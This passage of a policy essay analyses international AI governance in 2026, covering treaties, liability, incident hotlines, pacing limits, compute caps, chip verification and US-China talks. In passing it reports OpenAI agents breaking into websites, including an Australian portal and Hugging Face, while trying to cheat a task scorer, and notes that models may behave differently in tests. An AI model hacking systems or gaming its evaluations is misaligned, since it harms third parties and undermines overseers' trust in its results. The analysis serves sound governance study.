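The main reply to all four objections is that a country can keep its full legal authority and still lose control over what happens to it. OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). The American company's agents got in even though Australia had signed away none of its powers. Tran argues that even well-governed states remain exposed through shared infrastructure, data flows and supply chains.

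The earlier two-country example shows what a country might gain by giving up some authority. A's precautions alone left an 11.8% chance of a disaster. If a treaty made B take the same precautions, the chance would fall to about 4%. A could no longer choose a higher level of risk for itself, but it would gain some control over B's. The exchange is even better for a country that builds no frontier AI, because it has almost nothing to give up.

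A treaty is less attractive to the United States, which can already regulate most frontier developers through its own laws. It would restrict American companies more than anyone else's, and in return Washington would mainly get restraint by China, which is worth little if China cheats. A country's exposure to risks from abroad also doesn't prove that a treaty is the best remedy. The country may be able to recover some control more cheaply through vaccines and better-protected software.

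### Practical costs

Treaties are slow to negotiate, and AI may change a great deal during the talks. The failed talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention lasted longer than the time since 2017, when researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

International rules also tend to be weak. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, expect agreements with more members to rest on narrower common ground. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes, for example, that the drafters of the Council of Europe's convention deliberately kept its principles at "a high level of generality" so that countries could apply them flexibly. Weak standards do the most damage when they stop members from adopting stricter rules. A treaty can avoid this by setting only a minimum.

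Kerry and colleagues think a central AI regulator would be premature and prefer many overlapping bodies. If one of these fails, others can take over its work, and differences between them create natural experiments. They point to the internet, which has no central governing body, though they concede that its engineers had to add security and privacy protections later.

Policy experiments are most useful when everyone can survive the failures. Countries can safely try different rules for hiring tools and compare the results. But if one country tries a lax rule on models that could help make pathogens, the others may learn it was a mistake only when a disease reaches them.

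A treaty can also preserve early mistakes or an early distribution of power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 still recognises only countries that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India first tested one in 1974 and has never joined. An AI treaty that let today's AI leaders keep their frontier models and forbade everyone else to build equivalents would create a similar hierarchy, even if its only purpose were safety.

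The Montreal Protocol is more flexible. A two-thirds vote of its members can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, even for countries that voted against the change. This makes the treaty easier to correct, but people who worry about democratic control dislike binding countries without their consent. A compromise for AI would be to let a technical body update tests and compute thresholds, but require each country's approval for new obligations.

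### The duty not to cause harm abroad

States already have some duties to one another without an AI treaty. The classic case concerns a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted across the border and damaged crops and forests in Washington State. In 1935 the United States and Canada agreed to set up a tribunal with one member from each country and a neutral chairman. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938 for damage since 1932.

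In 1941 the tribunal added a general rule that no state has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The injury must be serious and shown by "clear and convincing evidence." The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct even though a private company ran it. This matters for AI because private companies build most frontier systems.

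The UN's International Law Commission (2001) extended the idea in draft articles on hazardous activities. They cover lawful activities that risk significant harm abroad through their "physical consequences". The commission chose not to list these activities because new technology would soon make any list out of date, so the articles could cover AI without naming it. A pathogen designed with AI would fit the definition, a false news story would not, and a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital is a borderline case. The articles give countries at risk a right to be consulted but no veto.

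In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) strengthened these duties in an advisory opinion on climate change. Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) explains that the duties to prevent significant environmental harm and to cooperate belong to customary law, which arises from the general practice of states. They therefore bind even countries that have joined no climate treaty, so the principle of consent has exceptions. The court also held that states must take more care when harm is more likely or more serious. According to the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog, states may not ignore plausible signs of risk.

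*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies similar reasoning to human extinction. It argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause extinction, based on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction. This is a reasonable extension of the law, but no international court has adopted it, and the ICJ's opinion concerned the environment.

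Even if courts accepted the argument, governments would owe only a duty of reasonable care, which they wouldn't breach just because a disaster happened. Nobody has settled what reasonable care over a frontier laboratory involves, and defining it would be one of the more useful things a treaty could do.

### Why liability is hard to establish

A country harmed by foreign AI would first need a court that could hear its case. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so in most cases the country could sue either of them there only with that state's agreement. The Trail Smelter tribunal existed only because Canada had agreed to it. A victim could sue the developer instead, but would face the questions about courts and applicable law that arose in the Australian mayor's case.

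Proving the cause would also be harder than it was at Trail. The smelter was in a known place, and scientists could study its fumes and the damaged crops. Somebody planning a cyberattack might use an American model, a Chinese open-weight model that someone else had modified, and instructions from an ordinary website. The victim would have to show which of these made a difference. Even Hugging Face, which specialises in AI, couldn't identify its attacker until OpenAI came forward.

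A state can also take every reasonable precaution and still be the source of serious harm abroad, as the *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* recognise. The victims may then have no claim against that state. Strict liability would solve this by making a company pay whether or not it was careless.

Nuclear power already works this way. Treaties make the operator of a reactor liable without proof of fault and bring all claims to one place. Tran describes the layers of money behind this promise in the Paris Convention:

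| Source of compensation | Minimum amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance | €700 million |
| The country's own public funds | €500 million |
| Funds shared between member states | €300 million |

A reactor has one operator, but an AI system may involve a developer, a cloud provider, a company that adapts the model and another that uses it. Tran points out that small companies near the end of this chain may be unable to pay. Putting all liability on the original developer would be simpler, but it could discourage the release of models that others adapt for harmless purposes. Google could meet an insurance requirement on the nuclear scale, but most start-ups could not, and the requirement could exclude countries with small insurance markets. Countries with little AI might also ask why they should contribute to a fund for other people's accidents.

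Another model is the compensation scheme of the vaccine programme Covax, which paid people injured by Covid-19 vaccines without requiring proof of fault, even in countries with weak courts. However, vaccination was a public good, whereas companies mostly develop AI for profit. Tran warns that public compensation could leave taxpayers covering the losses while companies keep the gains. The EU couldn't agree on the AI liability directive it had proposed for its own members, which suggests that a worldwide scheme would be hard to agree on. No scheme could compensate people for the worst disasters, so liability can supplement prevention but not replace it.

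### Where governments stand in late 2026

The American government openly opposes global rules on AI. In February, Kratsios told the summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI" and that governance must be local. He argued that a focus on safety protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. On 19 November, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), based on White House pool reports, gives the phrase as "robust regulation". The difference matters because someone who opposes only "globalist" rules could still support strict American ones.

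Washington is a little more flexible in practice than its stated position suggests. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that it joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing the summit's Delhi Declaration, after refusing to sign the statement from the previous summit in Paris. China also signed. In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", though the ministry described no specific mechanism. American opposition to global institutions therefore may not rule out a narrower deal with China.

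China presents itself as the defender of global rules. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered at a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) called for a consensus-based global framework "at an early date" and an important role for the United Nations. He also opposed stretching the idea of national security too far, presumably a reference to American chip controls. His specific promises were about access: 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, regional cooperation centres, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He proposed no limits on frontier development, and a consensus-based framework would let China block any it disliked.

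The day before the speech, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and several Asian countries among the founders, besides China. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organization as a push to shape AI governance outside the UN. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xinhua, China's state news agency, naturally emphasises such support.

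Countries without frontier developers want a say in the rules, but many want access to the technology at least as much. Kerry and colleagues observe that poorer countries often treat AI governance as part of economic development. A country may therefore join China's organisation more because it wants training and technology than because of its views on safety. India used its summit to bring Africa and Latin America into the discussion. An analyst quoted in NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* saw India as the country most confidently rejecting the idea of a race between two powers.

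The United States offers access too. Kratsios defines "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology, and he promises partners American-built systems under their own control. That control has limits, since the new US chip rule also covers exports to Indonesia and Brazil. Both had joined China's organisation four months earlier, so the rule can't explain their choice, but it shows why a country might want more than one supplier.

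### Countries outside a coalition of democracies

In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate their AI rules, share chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. Ryan objects that this leaves out many of the countries most exposed to the risks. An engineered disease would do more harm where hospitals have few spare beds, and a poorly secured power grid is easier to attack. Yet developing countries appear in the essay only as recipients of benefits that the coalition might choose to share.

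Ryan makes a practical argument as well as a moral one. A coalition can't easily check what happens outside its membership, and countries that had no part in writing its rules have less reason to follow them. He wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification and the most exposed states to have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.

His criticism is strongest for risks that depend on the least careful country, since a developer could move to a state that the coalition had ignored. It is weaker for risks from today's frontier laboratories. If the United States and a few allies made those laboratories safer, people in Kenya would benefit whether or not Kenya took part. Waiting for nearly 200 governments to agree could leave Kenyans exposed to those risks for longer.

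A small group could therefore act first and still give exposed countries a say in which dangers its tests cover and who is warned when something goes wrong. The International Law Commission's articles balance these two aims in a similar way.

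## Choosing an international agreement and checking that it is kept

A small group of countries that wanted to act first would still have to decide what to agree on. The table lists six kinds of agreement, starting with the one that requires the least of governments.

| Agreement | Risks it covers | Who must join | What others must check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for reporting incidents | Escaped agents, cyberattacks, accidents that look like attacks | The United States and China to begin with | Almost nothing | A government stays silent |
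| Shared testing standards | Misuse and loss of control | Countries with frontier developers or good testing bodies | That the tested model is the one in use | Models behave differently in tests |
| Limits on the pace of progress | Loss of control, and misuse that outruns defences | Every developer near the frontier | The abilities of unreleased models | Developers game the measure |
| Caps on training compute | Dangers that come with larger training runs | Countries with many AI chips | Where the chips are and what they compute | Better methods get the same result from less compute |
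| Treaty halting superintelligence | Loss of control, and a race for military advantage | Nearly every country in the end | Chips, training runs and research | A secret project, or a country that stays out |
| Single international developer | The same, plus unequal access to AI | Every country able to build frontier AI | That nobody else is building it | Members fight over control of it |

### Warnings and shared tests

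A channel for reporting incidents commits governments only to warn each other when something has gone wrong. The closest precedent followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. Soviet officials admitted the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted a convention that obliges a state to notify others of a nuclear accident whose effects may cross its border.

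An AI accident may leave no trace comparable to that of a nuclear accident. Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it, but learned who only when OpenAI came forward. A warning is therefore more useful than it would be after a nuclear accident, but the country at fault is also more tempted to stay silent. The channel should work best when silence would endanger that country. For example, if American AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would have a strong interest in telling Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack.

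Governments can pass on only what companies tell them, so California's usual 15-day limit for reporting serious incidents would be much too slow for a hotline.

Shared testing standards go further, because governments agree on what to test for before anything goes wrong. Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, without China. The British and American institutes could still test the Chinese model Kimi K3 because its developer was about to publish it. They couldn't have tested a model that a Chinese company kept for itself.

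Rivals may also hesitate to share their best tests. A thorough test of whether a model can help build a pathogen reveals a lot about how to build one, and a developer that has seen the questions can train its model on them. Two governments might therefore exchange methods and keep the questions secret. Sharing a test also doesn't commit anyone to act on a bad result.

### Limits on the pace of progress

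An agreement on pace would specify what happens after a bad result. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and move those limits over time. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

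Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here *N* is the number of words in the text, and *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next at each point. (In practice models predict fragments of words.) If the model gave every correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A probability of one half would give a perplexity of 2, so a lower number means a better model. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, works on any text and doesn't depend on a test that models will soon master.

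Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For instance, a developer might leave some kinds of text out of training, so that the model predicts them badly but remains just as capable at its tasks.

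Kaplan also objects that the limit would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it any better at predicting text. Models trained heavily on scored tasks may also learn to cheat the scorer, as OpenAI's agents were trying to do when they attacked Hugging Face. Kaplan works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but Anthropic also wants a pacing agreement, so he has little reason to invent difficulties.

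Perplexity is also an odd way to measure distance from human ability. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a fairly small version of GPT-3, a 2020 model that could do few people's jobs, if any. Negotiators could still use perplexity to compare models, but they would need something else to decide what level is dangerous.

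In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes using several warning signs instead of one scale. Her examples include rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, unusual increases in compute, and practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards, developers would slow or pause steps specified in advance.

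A developer would find it harder to game five signs than one. But somebody has to judge when the signs add up to a warning, and rivals will tend to see that warning in each other's laboratories. Whoever sets the thresholds must also revise them as models change. Leicht and Singer think most institutions, including governments, already can't keep up with AI.

Altman and Brockman addressed their proposal to laboratories. If only American laboratories accepted it, the leading country would slow down alone, and the slowdown could last only about as long as its lead. The proposal would become an international agreement if Chinese developers accepted the same limits and somebody could test their unreleased models.

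### Caps on training compute

A cap on training compute limits something physical, which avoids the problem of measuring a model's ability. The idea was reasonable when better models nearly always came from bigger training runs. But Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A worldwide cap at that level, which is the threshold in California's law, would have allowed all of those models.

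A fixed cap also gets weaker every year as algorithms improve. By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer that stayed at the cap could, after two years, build a model that would have taken nine times as much compute at the start, and after four years, one that would have taken 81 times as much. The parties could compensate by cutting the cap to a third of its level every year, but they would have to agree each time on how fast algorithms had improved.

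In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missile launchers, which satellites could count, but left out warheads, which satellites couldn't see. Both countries then added thousands of warheads without breaking the agreement by putting several on each missile. Under a compute cap, developers could similarly obey the limit on what inspectors can count and improve everything else.

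### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues try to close this gap by restricting research as well. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains the most detailed draft of a stricter treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to escape human control. Under their plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the advance toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers had learned to build it safely. People could keep using existing models.

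| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring, with approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid new training runs on the scale of a model that is nearly two years old.

Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A limit this low means a hidden cluster of that size couldn't do much harm quickly. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A cluster of 760 H100s, the limit in the new American export rule, would need about two weeks to reach 10²⁴.

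The restrictions on research are the most unusual part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could make the thresholds useless with little warning. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this kind of work, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Research on narrow applications such as self-driving cars would continue.

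Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, companies and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak secrets. The United States would give up its technological lead. Governments could also abuse the powers to centralise chips and track researchers, although the draft's supporters think that an unrestrained race would concentrate power even more. They think avoiding even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies all of this. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million could accept all their reasoning about verification and still reject the treaty.

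They list several ways the plan could fail. A country could stay out, or could sign and run a secret project. A member could also leave openly and start training before anyone could stop it, because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips would make this much slower but would also end the use of today's AI. The coalition would respond to such violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and members could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. A country that took the threat of extinction seriously might escalate very far, so the treaty itself could cause conflict.

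Timing may be the draft's biggest weakness. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They warned that once AI could do much of AI research, the rules would also have to cover how people run existing models, which would require more invasive inspection. Amodei's account of models helping to build their successors suggests that this point may be near or may already have passed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for the full treaty, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the rest in stages.

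### One developer for the world

Governments could instead build advanced AI together in a single consortium and forbid everyone else to build it, as Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). The consortium would put safety first and share the benefits among its members. With no competitor, it would have no reason to skip precautions to stay ahead.

The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until the controls worked, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The Soviets also refused to give up their veto over punishments, and they tested their own bomb in 1949.

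An AI consortium would face the same dispute over who gives up what first. American companies would have to hand over their best models and methods before China had proved that it had no secret project. Once the consortium was running, its members would still have to agree on who could use its models and for what. It would also need nearly all the inspections in the treaty to halt superintelligence, to check that nobody else was building a rival.

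### What inspectors could check today

The stricter agreements depend on knowing where the chips are and what people do with them. Some of this is already possible.

| What inspectors want to know | What they can establish now | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| How many new chips exist | Factory output, since few companies make advanced chips | Where every chip goes after resale |
| Where large data centres are | Location and rough size, from satellite images and electricity use | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
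| Whether small clusters exist | Very little without informants | Most of them |
| What a cooperative company is building | A good deal, with outside evaluators on site | Whether it has another project elsewhere |
| Whether banned research continues | What people publish or admit | Methods they keep secret |

Existing chips are harder to find than new ones. Suppose China signed a treaty and inspectors found 98.5% of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate. The missing chips, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months at half their peak speed. They would draw perhaps 15 megawatts, as much as a large factory might use. China could fairly raise the same concern about chips that American agencies might be hiding.

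Inspectors can miss a weapons programme if they check only what a country declares. In the 1980s, nuclear inspectors checked the facilities Iraq had declared and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq pursued a bomb in places they didn't visit. The discovery of this programme after the 1991 Gulf War led to an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to search for existing chips rather than rely on voluntary declarations, which wouldn't convince either side.

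Finding a chip doesn't show what it is computing. Engineers are working on tamper-resistant mechanisms that would prove what a chip had been computing, but these are at an early stage, and an owner could decline to install the software. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

Embedded evaluators can observe what satellites can't, such as the abilities of an unreleased model. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that such access is useful but can be limited, since OpenAI chose the period the investigators examined. An evaluator who works at a company permanently should miss less. But as Wagman points out, evaluators inside companies can't determine whether a rival government is running a secret project, and the Chinese government has no particular reason to believe an evaluator invited by an American company.

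A realistic agreement for the next year or two would therefore rely on large data centres and cooperative companies. Under such an agreement, an open attempt to build the world's biggest model would be much easier to detect than a modest project that used a clever new method.

### Getting reluctant countries to join

Even a well-verified agreement needs a way to bring in countries that would rather stay out. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals used trade restrictions to do this. From 1990, members banned imports of the main chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and they later banned imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Outsiders were exempt if they could show they were obeying the limits. A fund set up in 1990 also helped poorer members pay the extra costs. Every country eventually joined, and the economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment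 and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions were essential to the treaty's success.

One clause worked less well. The members had promised to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that a ban wasn't feasible, because customs officers couldn't tell how a factory had cleaned a circuit board.

This is a problem for the plan by Trager and colleagues to ban goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a forbidden model to design a car part. Trade restrictions should work much better on chips and the machines that make them, because these are physical objects from a few suppliers. They should work moderately well on AI services that companies sell openly, but they would do little about an open-weight model that anybody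 can download.

Simon Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States should be ready to threaten to "throttle" China, and to give up the threat in exchange for pacing by both sides. The obvious means of throttling are the existing restrictions on chips and rented compute. Their plan offers China more than Amodei's, under which the United States would try to lengthen its lead while asking for cooperation.

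How well this would work depends on how much China needs what the United States can withhold. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it may buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, 2026). An offer to sell more H200s would therefore probably gain Washington very little. But Bessent also thought that China's own chips were many years behind. If so, access to the newest American chips could be worth a great deal to China. Giving China those chips would shorten the American lead, so Washington would want the pacing rules to be working first.

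The Montreal Protocol's threat applied equally to every outsider, and any country could escape it by joining or complying. A threat by one rival against another is easier to mistake for plain hostility. China would have to believe that the restrictions would end if it agreed to pace, and the frequent changes in American chip policy give it little reason to believe that. It could also respond by cutting off rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

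### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments have so far tried only the least demanding kind of agreement. On 24 September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that they had held their first dialogue on AI during the latest round of economic consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent had met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the talks produced a proposal for a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

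The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the leaders to go further by discussing pacing, defining urgent safety concerns and sharing some AI research. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was more doubtful that they would, but didn't rule it out.

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and the governments then published matching statements. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account, which describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has the same two points but gives the timing of the next exchange as "by" November rather than in November.

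The statements also use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text still calls it AI. This hardly matters for a hotline, but defining the subject of a treaty so differently in two languages would cause serious problems.

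The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to an Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Neither government has promised to slow down, cap or test anything. At the September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

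The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, said that on 10 November Bessent expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They had also agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to the same article. A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

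Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they held hands and hugged briefly, in the same week that Washington tightened its chip controls. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military AI.

His words could be read as two different promises. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A missile defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The account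 comes from the American side, and China does not seem to have confirmed it in the same terms.

The understanding looks wider than the one before it. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) reports that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. That promise was narrow, and each country already had strong reasons of its own to keep it. Either promise would be very hard to verify, because an inspector would have to know what software a commander relies on in a war.

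If the Chinese commerce ministry's description is right, the AI dialogue has met at least once, in September. There seems to be no public report of the separate session due in November, and it isn't clear that the incident channel is working yet. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Deadlock, or a pact without trust

The limited results fit the view of Chatham House, the British think tank, that enforceable agreements are politically impossible for now. It argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Other countries mostly want access to the technology and are unwilling to press for strict rules. Chatham House therefore expects serious cooperation only after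 a crisis, when doing nothing would clearly be worse than coordinating.

The argument about American incentives is too strong. American law can restrain American developers but not Chinese ones, and Chinese restraint is the main thing the American government could gain from a treaty. It doesn't seem to want this enough now to make concessions for it, but that could change if it came to fear Chinese accidents as much as Chinese competition.

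China's objection is more serious, but it applies to some agreements much more than others. Running an incident channel or counting large data centres from space requires no access to model weights. Several leading Chinese companies already publish the weights of their best models, so for those models the sensitive part is the training method. The objection would count heavily against embedded evaluators and the treaty to halt superintelligence.

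Wagman disagrees that a pact has to wait for better relations. She argues that the two countries are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military AI, but that neither gains if it loses control of its systems or if somebody uses them for a biological attack. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible. A pact would have to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the better choice.

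She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and whose members include the United States and China. Members evaluate one another's controls and publish lists of countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere then become wary of those countries, so a bad rating costs a country money even though no court imposes a fine. An AI body could publish similar ratings, although cutting off a small country's banks is much easier than isolating the United States or China.

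Nuclear arms control is better evidence that deep mistrust doesn't rule out an agreement. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Inspectors could count missiles and check how many warheads each one carried. But inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. So an agreement can work for some years without trust, but only if both governments want it.

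It also needs time between the discovery of cheating and the harm. A country that found a few extra Russian warheads would still have had thousands of its own, but one that discovered a secret AI project late might have much less time to respond, and better algorithms would shorten that time further. Wagman's argument is therefore convincing for a pact on very large training runs, which need data centres that are hard to hide, but much less convincing for a pact on research.

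The United Nations has a smaller role in either account. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which all member states can take part. Neither can make binding rules. China's foreign ministry wants the UN at the centre of AI governance while China continues to talk to Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Chatham House warns that the UN's habit of deciding by consensus tends to produce weak texts. The panel could still be useful to countries with no testing body, and to negotiators who need an assessment of the risks that neither Washington nor Beijing wrote.

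If Chatham House is right that governments will act only after a crisis, their response will depend largely on what they have prepared beforehand. After the Chernobyl accident, governments agreed on a convention within five months, partly because in January 1985 experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had written guidelines on reporting accidents. Hardly anyone had paid attention to the guidelines before the accident.
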